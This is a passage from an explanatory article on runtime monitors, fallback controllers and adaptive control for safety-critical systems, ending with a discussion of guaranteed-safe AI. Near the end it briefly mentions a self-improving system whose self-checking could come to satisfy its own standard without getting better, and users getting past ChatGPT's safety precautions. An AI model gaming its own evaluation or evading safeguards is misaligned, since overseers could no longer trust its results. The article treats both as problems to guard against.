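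Since nobody knows in advance which bets will win, the monitor has to learn them. Kurečka and colleagues compared several ways to do this for a robot that moves left 90 percent of the time. A monitor given the wind in advance would need about 130 steps to detect that the model no longer fits. One that learned a separate probability for every position and action took about 2,100, because it had to learn the same wind again in each place. A monitor that used only the model's predicted probabilities, as Henzinger and colleagues' scores do, took about 1,200. One that could also use the robot's position took about 350.

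When the robot moved left and right equally often, the monitor based on predicted probabilities could not detect the wind, because the errors in the two directions cancelled out. So a monitor can have a valid limit on false alarms and still miss an obvious change.

Kurečka and colleagues' own monitor splits its starting total across 300 betting strategies, and the successful ones soon make up most of the total. It requires a finite number of possible outcomes and rectangularity, the independence condition that robust verification also uses. They tested it on 925 combinations of systems, errors and models. In the 148 cases where the model was correct, it raised an alarm in fewer than 5 percent of runs. A monitor that knew the true probabilities detected an error in 210,221 runs. Kurečka and colleagues' monitor missed the error in 5 percent of those runs, compared with 15.8 percent for the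 score-based method and 21.5 percent for the method that learned each probability separately.

### Monitoring the barrier function itself

A monitor can also check only the condition that a safety proof depends on, rather than the whole model. For random systems, some proofs use a barrier function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If B starts at 0.01, the system has at most a 1 percent chance of ever becoming unsafe, by the same reasoning as for the gambler's total.

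When a neural network has learned B from data, the third condition may be false from the start or become false when the environment changes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this condition by betting that B will rise. The monitor needs the measured state and the function B, but no model of how the system moves. The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately.

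The monitor was tested on π0.5, a pre-trained network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The tests introduced faults such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With the monitor stopping the arm whenever it raised an alarm, that number fell to 19. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

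In some faulty runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm. This happened even though Cao and colleagues had chosen a threshold that favoured early alarms. Compared with the ordinary threshold, theirs reduced the share of faulty runs in which the arm left the workspace from 22 to 11 percent, but raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 percent per run.

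*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader family of functions, including those used to prove that a system will eventually reach its goal. The monitor must be able to calculate beforehand how far the function could fall in one step, so that no bet can push the total below zero. It also keeps part of its starting total in reserve. A betting strategy may lose money during a long period of normal operation, and a total that has fallen to 0.001 would have to grow 20,000-fold to reach 20. The reserve funds new bets that start without these losses.

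### How long does detection take?

A monitor that reacts quickly to weak evidence also raises more false alarms. The statistician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how far anyone can improve this trade-off. If false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay before a monitor detects a change is at least about

ln(mean time to a false alarm) / divergence.

The divergence measures how different the new behaviour is from the old. If outcome i had probability pᵢ before the change and has probability qᵢ after it, the divergence is Σ qᵢ·ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). It is also the fastest rate at which a gambler betting against a single exact model can grow the logarithm of their total.

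Suppose a hazard's rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent per step. The divergence is 0.02·ln 2 + 0.98·ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039. If the detector is allowed one false alarm per million steps on average, detection takes about ln(10^6)/0.0039 ≈ 3,500 steps, during which the hazard occurs about 70 times. Allowing one false alarm per thousand steps would only halve the delay, because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

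Larger changes are much easier to detect:

| Change | Steps to detection | Hazards in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate rises from 1% to 2% | About 3,500 | About 70 |
| Hazard rate rises from 1% to 20% | About 32 | About 6 |
| A normally distributed reading shifts by one standard deviation | About 28 | Depends on the system |

Seventy occurrences may be acceptable if the hazard is a skid that the car can correct, but the monitor is useless if the hazard is a crash. In that case, engineers need to monitor something that changes earlier or more visibly, such as how much the wheels slip. The best thing to monitor is an event that the model rules out completely, because observing it once is enough to show that the model no longer fits.

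Robust models slow detection further. If the proof covers hazard rates up to 1.5 percent, the monitor has to distinguish a rate of 2 percent from 1.5 percent instead of from 1 percent. This takes about 18,000 steps, during which about 360 hazards occur. But the monitor no longer raises alarms about rates between 1 and 1.5 percent, where the guarantee still holds.

Giacobbe and colleagues prove an upper bound on how long their method takes to detect a lasting violation. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and each bet's expected score is at least 0.1, a suitable constant bet with the full starting total raises the alarm within about 4,200 observations with 90 percent probability. This calculation allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Halving the expected score quadruples the bound.

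### Mechanisms that are not in use

All these estimates assume that the change affects what the monitor observes. A car with weak brakes can drive for an hour on an empty road without any sign of the fault. Its speed and position match the model in every cycle because the braking equation applies only when the car brakes. ModelPlex's model monitor would correctly report no violation, since the car has done nothing that the model excludes. But the car's safe following distance depends on how quickly it could stop, and the monitor has no data on that.

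Gentle braking doesn't help much either, because a wet road that allows at most 4 m/s² still allows the 1 m/s² that a driver uses to slow down for a bend. The fault becomes visible only when the controller tries to brake harder than the road allows. A car braking fully from 20 m/s should slow to 19.4 m/s after a tenth of a second. On the wet road it slows only to 19.6 m/s, so a good monitor can raise an alarm almost immediately. But by then the car may be only 33 metres from an obstacle when it needs 50 metres to stop.

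Giacobbe and colleagues' experiments show the same difficulty in systems where a fault matters only some of the time. They ran each setting 50 times. The table gives the results for the version of their monitor that learns mainly from observations in similar states:

| System and change | Observations that violate the condition | Runs with an alarm | Median delay in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
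| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 50 of 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 50 of 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 of 50 | – |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 34 of 50 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, action 5% too weak | 100% | 16 of 50 | – |
| Linear controller, action 20% too weak | 100% | 50 of 50 | 2,264 |

The violations in the tanks were also weaker than those in the building, so their rarity is only part of the explanation. Strength matters independently of rarity. For the linear controller, a 5 percent weakness affected every observation, but most runs ended before the monitor could distinguish it from random variation.

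A controller can obtain the data missing from passive driving by deliberately testing the mechanism, which is an intervention in the causal sense. When nobody is behind it, the car could brake fully for a fifth of a second. Its speed should fall by 1.2 metres per second, but on the wet road it would fall by only 0.8. The test would annoy passengers, though, and the result would apply only to that stretch of road. The controller could instead use indirect signs such as rain or temperature, but this requires another assumption about how those signs relate to grip.

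### Monitors that share the controller's sensors

A monitor checks measurements, so it can be wrong in the same way as the controller. Suppose the tank's gauge always reads two litres low. If the real level rises from 9 to 9.3 litres, the gauge shows a rise from 7 to 7.3. This change matches the 0.3 litres expected from the flow, so the model monitor's check passes, and it keeps passing while the tank overflows.

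The same monitor can detect other faults in the gauge. If the gauge sticks at 7 litres while water flows in, the next check fails. If it shows only 90 percent of every change, the check fails once the missing 10 percent exceeds the tolerance. The monitor misses the constant error because subtracting one reading from the other cancels it out.

Mitsch and Platzer's wider model does not remove this problem. It allows the measured level to differ from the real level, but assumes the difference is never larger than u. If u is 0.02 litres and the real error is 2 litres, one of the proof's assumptions is false, and the monitor cannot detect this because it has no other measurement to check against.

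A second gauge of the same type may not help, just as Ariane 5's identical backup unit did not. Suppose each of two tank gauges has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million. If a tenth of each gauge's failures come from frost that disables both, the chance is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher.

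A monitor usually works better if it uses a different kind of sensor from the controller. A float switch at a tank's ten-litre mark measures much less than a gauge, but it does not share the gauge's calibration. In a driverless car, a monitor that relies on the same camera network as the controller has little chance of detecting a barrier that the network missed. Radar or a map of current road works might reveal the barrier, though fog or an outdated map would cause other errors.

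### Alarms too frequent to act on

Mitsch and Platzer warn that monitors based on exact models are likely to trigger the fallback controller rather often. Bohrer and colleagues' ground robot had this problem on wide curves despite its tolerance, and Prebet and colleagues relaxed their check in the highway study to avoid it.

With a probabilistic model, collecting more data makes this problem worse. Kurečka and colleagues point out that a single model learned from data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm is known to be justified before monitoring begins. A sensitive enough monitor will eventually raise it, even if the error is too small to endanger the guarantee. Their monitor instead tests whether the system is still within the range that the proof covers, which is more useful.

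Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms if changes are rare. Suppose the environment has changed in one of every 10,000 drives, and the monitor always detects the change but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of normal drives. In 10,000 drives there will be about 500 false alarms and one real alarm, and anyone who has to respond will soon stop taking them seriously. Lowering the false-alarm probability to one in 100,000 leaves about one false alarm for every ten real ones. But a betting monitor's total must then reach 100,000 instead of 20 before it raises an alarm, which takes about four times as long if the total grows by a constant percentage at each step.

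A monitor may also raise a correct alarm about a harmless change. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulated systems, an added disturbance made the barrier function's condition false, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of a million runs. The system did not become unsafe in any of them. The alarms correctly indicated that the proof no longer applied, but stopping the system each time would have interrupted about 470,000 safe runs.

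## What can a controller do after its model has failed?

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the proof no longer covers what happens next, but the machine keeps moving. A car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in half a second, and something has to control it over that distance. A fallback controller, whose safety depends on fewer assumptions, can take over. Alternatively, the system can revise its model and continue under a new guarantee, but this takes time, so a system that adapts usually needs a fallback controller as well.

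### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to upgrade control software while the system was running. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues) describes its three parts. The main controller performs well but is too complex to verify, often because it contains neural networks. The fallback controller is simple enough to verify. A switching rule decides which controller acts in each control period.

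The fallback controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can meet the specification. The switching rule has to keep the system inside the part of this region that a proof covers. Before a command from the main controller takes effect, the rule computes every state the command could lead to up to the next decision. If all of these states are in the proved part of the region, the main controller may act; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over at once.

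The system is then safe by induction. It starts in the region, and each command that the rule accepts keeps it there. When the rule rejects a command, the fallback controller takes over from a state in the region, where its proof applies.

A rule that checked only the present state would intervene too late. Suppose the car makes a decision every half second and the fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s the car needs about 33 metres to stop, so the fallback controller could still succeed at 34 metres from an obstacle. But if the main controller accelerates at 2 m/s² for the next half second, the car will then be 23.75 metres from the obstacle and moving at 21 m/s. It now needs almost 37 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.5 m/s even with the fallback controller braking. A correct rule rejects this acceleration unless the car is at least 47 metres away, which covers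 the 10.25 metres it travels before the next decision and the 36.75 metres it then needs to stop.

Mitsch and Platzer make the same point about invariants. A monitor that waits until the system has left the invariant reacts too late, because the fallback controller's proof applies only inside it. Any delay before the alarm uses up distance, so the region needs a margin for that too.

Maderbacher and colleagues tested the architecture on a simulated racing car. The car has to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within two time units of touching them. The fallback controller steers to the middle of the track and stops. Calculating the first recoverable region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. During the race, checking whether a command keeps the car in the region takes about 10 milliseconds.

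The first region is smaller than it could be because the calculation is cautious. When the main controller's proposed action would leave the region, the program tries to prove that the fallback controller would also succeed from the new states. The attempt takes less than a second. If the proof succeeds, the program adds those states to the region, so entering them on later laps doesn't trigger a switch to the fallback controller. Testing neighbourhoods of states four times as wide reduced the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803, but the proofs failed more often, and the fallback controller took over 268 times instead of 123.

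All of these proofs use the original model of the car. If oil made the track slippery, the program would keep adding states from which the car in the model could recover but the real car could not.

### What the fallback controller assumes

A fallback controller is useful after an alarm only if its own assumptions still hold despite whatever caused the alarm. In the water tank, a suitable fallback is to close the inlet and drain at 1 litre per second. This works for any unmodelled inflow up to 1 litre per second, so it easily handles one of 0.1 litres per second. Assuming that the inflow stays within this limit is much weaker than assuming x′ = f.

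If a wet road triggers the braking car's alarm, however, a fallback controller whose proof assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² loses its guarantee for the same reason as the main controller. Engineers have to calculate the fallback's recoverable region for wet roads, where the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

Tests under ordinary conditions can overstate how reliable a fallback controller is when the car needs it. Suppose emergency stops fail once in 1,000 attempts on dry roads and once in 10 on ice. If ice is rare in the tests, few stops will fail overall. But if 90 percent of the alarms that trigger the fallback controller occur on ice, it will fail about 9 percent of the time it is needed (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.001).

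Even a fallback controller with weak assumptions needs the limit on deviation that Mitsch and Platzer require. A burst pipe that pours 5 litres per second into a tank with one litre of room fills it in a quarter of a second, even with the drain fully open. If the controller measures the level every half second, the tank may overflow before any alarm. When nobody knows a limit, their monitors still detect the deviation at the next measurement and start the fallback as early as possible. Mitsch and Platzer describe this as a best effort, not guaranteed safety.

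### Machines that cannot stop

A car's fallback controller needs its assumptions to hold only until the car stops. Braking from 20 metres per second takes 3.3 seconds on a dry road and 5 seconds on a wet one. Once stopped, the car needs no steering, sensors or tyre model to stay in place, although other traffic may still hit it.

An aircraft's fallback controller, by contrast, has to keep the aircraft flying until it lands. Until then, it needs working sensors and control surfaces, and a reasonably accurate model of how the aircraft responds. Suppose the controller makes ten decisions per second and its model may be wrong by ε = 0.0001 per step. Under the formula 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, model error could lower the probability of staying safe by up to 0.5 percentage points during a five-second stop and by up to 70 percentage points during a 20-minute flight to an airport.

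A fallback controller for an aircraft has to turn, descend and land, possibly in bad weather, so it is more complex and harder to verify than one that only has to stop a car. Even a car that stops must eventually move again, and if the road is still wet, its controller needs a model that includes wet roads.

### Narrowing a range of possible values

A system can start with a wide range of possible models and use measurements to rule some out. Suppose an unmodelled pipe changes the volume in the ten-litre tank by a constant w litres per second. The engineers know only that w is between −0.2 and 0.2. The robust rule for T = 0.5 seconds is f ≤ (10 − x)/0.5 − 0.2, which protects against the largest possible inflow.

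Each reading of the level is accurate to within 0.01 litres, so the difference between two readings is accurate to within 0.02 litres. Two readings taken one control period (half a second) apart therefore determine w to within 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 litres per second, and two taken ten periods apart determine it to within 0.02/5 = 0.004. If w is really 0.1 and the readings happen to be exact, the range of possible values for w shrinks to 0.06–0.14 after one period and to 0.096–0.104 after ten.

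The rule now has to subtract only 0.104 instead of 0.2, so the controller can fill the tank to 9.998 litres instead of 9.95, ignoring the margin for gauge errors. The guarantee holds throughout, because the range always contains the true value of w. New data can only shrink the range, so any flow that was safe under the old range is also safe under the new one.

*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) proves this for a broad class of systems with unknown constant parameters. The barrier functions keep a buffer between the system and the safety limit. For a single parameter, the buffer's size is ϑ²/(2Γ), where ϑ is the largest possible error in the parameter and Γ is how fast the controller adapts its estimate. If measurements halve ϑ, the buffer shrinks to a quarter of its size. Raising Γ also shrinks it, but Lopez and colleagues warn that fast adaptation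 has well-known undesirable effects.

In one simulation, an aircraft flew a half loop with a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second and two unknown aerodynamic parameters. Measurements during the manoeuvre narrowed the ranges of possible values for these parameters by 63 and 90.5 percent. The aircraft could then reach 97.9 percent of the pitch-rate limit without exceeding it. In a second simulation, the aircraft's nose moved gently up and down, and the ranges shrank by only 16.5 and 77.3 percent because this motion provided less information about the parameters.

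### When the true value moves

The proof for the tank assumes that w is constant. Suppose w rises from 0.1 to 0.15 after the range has shrunk to 0.096–0.104. The rule still subtracts 0.104, so the level can reach 10.023 litres. The original rule allowed for any inflow up to 0.2, so its guarantee would have survived the change, but the system lost that guarantee when it narrowed the range.

In this case, the next reading alone puts w between 0.11 and 0.19, which doesn't overlap with the old range. The two ranges cannot both be right if w is constant, so the controller can detect the change and return to the original range. A smaller change takes longer to detect. If w rises only to 0.12, the controller needs three periods of new readings before their range no longer overlaps with the old one.

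A controller can also forget old readings, but then it never learns w as precisely. Suppose w changes by at most 0.01 litres per second in any one second. Readings over the last n control periods determine the average inflow during that time to within 0.04/n. The present inflow may differ from that average by up to 0.0025n. The total uncertainty,

0.04/n + 0.0025n,

is smallest at n = 4, where it is 0.02 litres per second. The best choice is therefore to use only the last two seconds of data, which leaves five times as much uncertainty as ten periods with a constant inflow. If w can jump at any moment, no past reading limits its next value, and only the original range is safe.

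### Choosing among models verified in advance

Narrowing a range works when the uncertainty is about numbers. For other kinds of uncertainty, engineers can prepare several models, each with its own verified control rule. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), the controller takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model. After each action, a monitor for each model checks whether the observed result is consistent with that model, and the controller drops the model if it isn't.

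Fulton and Platzer create the models with programs that change the equations, the control rule and the proof together. One program adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the control rule to allow for it. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and requires the controller to stay clear of the whole circle. Most of this happens before deployment, so the controller does not have to wait for a new proof when the data rule out a model.

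The system stays safe if the original list contains an accurate model and at least one action is always safe under all the remaining models. The data never contradict the accurate model, so the controller never drops it, and every action the controller takes is safe under it. If the controller has dropped every model, none of them was accurate, and the guarantee no longer applies.

In a simulated cruise control test, an unknown factor made the car accelerate more or less than commanded. The factor changed between episodes but stayed constant within each one. The method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method had 204.

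For the braking car, the list might contain a dry-road model and a wet-road model. At 20 m/s, the car keeps a gap of 50 metres, which is safe under both. A hard stop at 6 m/s² would rule out the wet-road model, and the car could then shorten the gap to 33 metres. If it later began to rain, the controller would already have removed the correct model from the list.

Putting the wet-road model back on the list may come too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 33 metres from a stationary obstacle, cannot stop in time on a wet road, so no action is safe under both models. The controller has to put the model back while the gap is still at least 50 metres, or slow down first. Fulton and Platzer restore the full list only when the car moves from one part of its task to the next, such as from an intersection to a pedestrian crossing. They require that every state in which one part can end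 is a safe starting state for the next.

### Proving a new guarantee during operation

If a new situation matches none of the models that engineers prepared, the system needs a new proof, which recent work has made faster to produce. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a neural controller and a neural barrier function that worked until a new obstacle appeared. The method changes both networks only inside a box around the obstacle.

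Inside the box, the program first tries to repair the barrier function by recalculating only the last layer of its network. With the other layers fixed, this is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly. If this repair fails, the program adjusts the controller as well, and if that also fails, it retrains both networks for the box. It checks the conditions at grid points, with enough margin to cover the states between them. Finally, it verifies that the system can safely cross into and out of the box.

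The method found a valid repair for every new obstacle in four simulated systems. The table shows the times in seconds for the first and third obstacles, with B1 and B2 standing for two standard test problems:

| System | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 | 14 | 1,516 |
| B2 | 50 | 11 | 1,310 |
| Mountain car | 322 | 29 | 1,114 |
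| Pendulum | 932 | 86 | More than 7,200 |

Most later repairs were faster because the program could reuse an earlier repair. Full retraining did not finish within two hours for the second or third obstacle in any of the four systems.

These times are short for a proof, but a robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers 14 metres during a 14-second repair and over 900 metres during the longest one. Unless its sensors detect the obstacle from that far away, it has to stop or stay in a region that the obstacle doesn't affect. Lv and colleagues intend their method for mines and similar places, where changes are rare and last long enough to justify a repair. They also assume that the equations of motion stay the same, so the method can handle a barrier across the road but not ice on it.

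*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) updates a barrier function while the robot is moving, and also handles changed disturbances and weaker actuators. The method stores the function on a grid and solves the game between the controller and the disturbance step by step. In simulations, the controller chose an action 50 times per second, and the program updated the function one to three times per second. Each update looks 0.1 seconds further ahead, so a calculation from scratch would need between 7 and 20 seconds to look two seconds ahead. The method instead starts from the existing function, which is usually wrong only near the change.

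They simulated a wheeled robot that could detect obstacles only at short range and had to keep moving at at least 0.1 metres per second. The robot collided both when the program recalculated the function from scratch and when the program combined separate barrier functions for the individual obstacles. With local updates on an ordinary processor, the robot avoided collisions in nine of ten runs. The researchers suspect that a communication delay caused the collision in the other run.

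If the environment stays the same after a change, each local update can only reduce the set of states that the function wrongly treats as safe. But the robot is not guaranteed to be safe in the meantime, because it may already be in a state from which no action can save it when a new obstacle appears or a disturbance grows. Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for environments that change in occasional steps, not continuously.

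Learning the changed dynamics can take longer still. In a physical experiment in *Neural Barriers* (2026), a network that learned the model's error during operation closely matched the measured error only from 35 seconds onwards. A comparison controller that also adapted, but estimated the error less accurately, violated its safety limit when the dynamics changed drastically.

Cao and colleagues' program updates the barrier function and the controller only between runs. This suits a robot arm that performs many short tasks, but a system that runs for months has no break for updates unless its fallback controller can create one.

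### Learning that requires a risk

A controller can rule out a wrong model only by taking an action for which the models predict different results. Fulton and Platzer allow such an experiment if it is safe under every remaining model, and their controller prefers these experiments to other safe actions. They prove that the controller eventually drops every wrong model if a safe experiment is always available.

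Sometimes no safe action can show which model is correct. For example, a driver may not know whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne truck. Fulton and Platzer's method forbids crossing, because crossing is unsafe under the model in which the bridge is too weak. Waiting in front of the bridge is safe but reveals nothing about its strength. The truck therefore stays where it is until someone provides other information, such as the engineers' drawings.

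A controller that ignores this restriction may learn faster, but its experiments may cause the accident that the guarantee should prevent. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on self-improving robots and finds that trial and error is much harder for robots than for software. A failed trial can damage hardware or injure people nearby, and nobody can simply undo it. Measurements are noisy, so researchers need repeated trials to learn whether a change helped.

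Zhou and colleagues raise a further problem for systems that also revise how they check their own updates. A checking procedure that judges changes to itself could come to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. They want an independent evaluator that the system can neither train on nor modify. For a controller that repairs its own guarantee, the same restrictions apply to the specification and the proof checker.

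### Rohrs's counterexamples

Adaptation can also make a stable system unstable. By the early 1980s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers, which continually change their own gains, were stable. The proofs assumed that the model had the right form and that only its parameter values were unknown. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that the system can become unstable when the model leaves out a fast part of it.

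In their best-known example, the model is y′ = −y + 2u, where y is the output and u is the control action. The controller chooses

u = k·r − K·y,

where r is the desired output and k and K are gains that it adjusts. The aim is for y to respond as quickly as the reference system y_m′ = −3y_m + 3r. With k = 1.5 and K = 1, it does so exactly. In the model, the system is stable for every positive K.

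The real system also has a lag of about 0.13 seconds between the command and its effect. With fixed gains, this lag is harmless as long as K is below about 17. Above that, the controller's corrections arrive too late and are too strong, so the output oscillates more and more. Since K = 1 is enough, the margin looks large.

But the adaptive controller does not keep K at 1. It compares the measured output with the reference and changes the gains according to

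K′ = γ·e·y and k′ = −γ·e·r,

where e is the difference y − y_m and γ is the speed of adaptation. Suppose the desired output is 2, and a small disturbance δ makes the measured output oscillate around it. Then e = δ and y = 2 + δ, so e·y = 2δ + δ². The first term averages out to zero, but δ² is never negative. K therefore drifts upwards for as long as the disturbance lasts.

With a constant r, the output settles at the desired value whenever k = K + 0.5, for example at K = 1 and k = 1.5 or at K = 10 and k = 10.5. As K drifts upward, the controller raises k with it, which keeps the average output close to its target and hides the drift for a long time. Eventually K passes 17 and the system becomes unstable.

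Rohrs and colleagues found that a reference signal oscillating at certain frequencies can also drive the gains up. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, because almost every real system has fast dynamics that its model omits.

Karl Johan Åström's *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983) had analysed an earlier version of the example, focusing on the signals that drive the adaptation. A constant reference does not contain enough information to determine two gains, so a disturbance can push them along the line k = K + 0.5. A reference that varies slowly in several ways would determine both gains without exciting the lag. Lack of information was also the difficulty in Lopez and colleagues' gentle flight, where the data barely constrained one of the parameters. Their method keeps the whole range of values that fit the data,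 whereas the controller in Rohrs's example relies on a single estimate that can drift.

Later researchers found several ways to stop the drift. The controller can pause adaptation whenever the error is small enough to come from a disturbance, constantly pull the gains back towards their starting values, or keep each gain below a fixed limit. *A Counter to Rohrs's Counterexample* (Hussain, Matsutani, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2013) proves that, with such limits, the adaptive system's signals stay bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. In the example, a limit of K ≤ 10 would prevent the instability and still let the controller adapt over a wide range. But choosing the limit requires some idea of how large the omitted lag might be, so the new guarantee depends on an assumption about the part of the system that the model leaves out.

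### The X-15 crash

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The aircraft had made 64 earlier flights with its MH-96 control system, which adapted its gains in flight. This helped because the aircraft's control surfaces have little effect in the thin air near the edge of space but a strong effect lower down. The MH-96 raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it, so it could keep the gains high without a detailed model of the atmosphere.

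On its last flight, the X-15 climbed to about 266,000 feet. During the climb, an electrical disturbance impaired the control system and added to Adams's workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered, but the aircraft was then diving steeply into denser air, where the gains needed to fall. The MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation that kept it from lowering the pitch gain. The pitching grew more violent, and the aircraft broke apart at more than 60,000 feet.

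The investigators concluded that the adaptive system was only partly to blame. They found that Adams had probably misread an instrument and might have suffered from vertigo, which helps to explain why the aircraft left its heading. But the MH-96 failed after he had recovered from the spin. Its rule for adjusting the gains, which had worked under ordinary conditions, failed in a dive that the earlier flights had not included.

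The designers of the MH-96 had no proof that its adaptation was stable. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a modern adaptive controller whose design starts from such a proof and allows for actuator limits. They argue that a controller of this kind could prevent similar accidents. Their results support this, but the simulations also depend on a model of the aircraft, and few measurements exist of how an X-15 behaves after a hypersonic spin.

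## Could general-purpose AI systems be given guarantees of this kind?

A general-purpose AI system can write software, order chemicals and advise a patient, so its environment includes far more than a tank or an airframe. Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless propose "guaranteed safe AI", which would give such systems guarantees built from the same three parts as the tank's: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

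The AI system proposes an output, such as a plan or a design, which takes effect only if the verifier shows that it meets the specification in the world model. So the verifier doesn't have to prove anything about the system's internal workings. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that present tools can't verify even a small AI model, because it has a few billion parameters.

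One of the paper's examples is an AI system that decides which DNA orders a laboratory may fill. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. The verifier checks that the risk from each order stays below a set bound. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The tank's model therefore has to cover the water level, while the DNA model has to cover whatever a customer might do with the molecule.

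The paper argues that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper offers bridge building as a model for AI. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is more encouraging for systems governed by well-understood physics than for systems that deal with people.

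### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully. The examples in the last column apply their scale to the water tank:

| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | A controller trained on recordings |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A network that predicts the level |
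| 2 | Causal models from a learned generator, which people test against known scientific models | A program that proposes equations and gives x′ = f enough weight |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | x′ = f, after engineers have checked it |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics | An equation with error limits derived from the physics of water |
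| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | "The commanded flow is never above 1" |

Audited causal models are at level 3. Experts can examine each mechanism separately, but an audit can easily miss one that nobody thought of, such as the braking car's hot brakes.

A level 4 model would be harder to get wrong in this way, since heat is part of the physics. But deriving and verifying such models would take immense computation, and the laws of physics alone don't determine whether a particular road is wet today. The paper places hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because engineers rarely prove that their equations follow from fundamental physics.

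Level 5 offers the most certainty but covers the fewest specifications. "The tank never overflows" cannot hold in all possible worlds, because in some of them a pipe bursts. The specifications that can hold are mostly statements about the system's own outputs. These can still be useful. For instance, NVIDIA offers a tool that uses formal logic to verify which permissions an AI agent's policy grants.

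A single system can combine several levels, with strong models of its machinery and weaker ones of society. To account for people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict what a particular person will do, but if the set is too wide, the system may be unable to prove any useful action safe, as with the robot that cannot cross the station hall.

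### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that no world model could be accurate enough. It has four steps:

1. A guarantee carries over to the real world only if the model is accurate about everything the specification depends on.
2. For a general-purpose AI system, this includes people, economies and ecosystems.
3. These are too complex, and in part too chaotic, for anyone to model accurately enough.
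4. Therefore, nobody can give such a system a guarantee that carries over.

Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers verified the design of the Mars rover Perseverance's landing software, but their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson adds that even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the world's present state.

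Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, as in their formula for a model that may be wrong at each step. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, develops this reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without being precise, and that may be enough for a safety proof. Such a bound may be possible even for a chaotic system. Nobody can forecast London's temperature for a particular day next year, but a model that puts it below 60 degrees is enough to show that equipment rated for 60 degrees will withstand the heat.

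This reply weakens the first step, because the truth only has to fall within the model's bounds. But if a model of the economy allows investors to react in any way, the verifier has to reject every policy. Widening the bounds also doesn't add hazards that the model leaves out. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible.

Dickson held that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann answers that proving a virus harmless takes much less. One would check every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. If the check is feasible, it shows how a cautious model can replace an enormous simulation, though Ammann concedes that the wider plan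 is too hard for current capabilities. The check would also cover only infection of human cells, so a sequence for a toxin or a crop disease could pass, even though the specification in the DNA example rules out toxins too.

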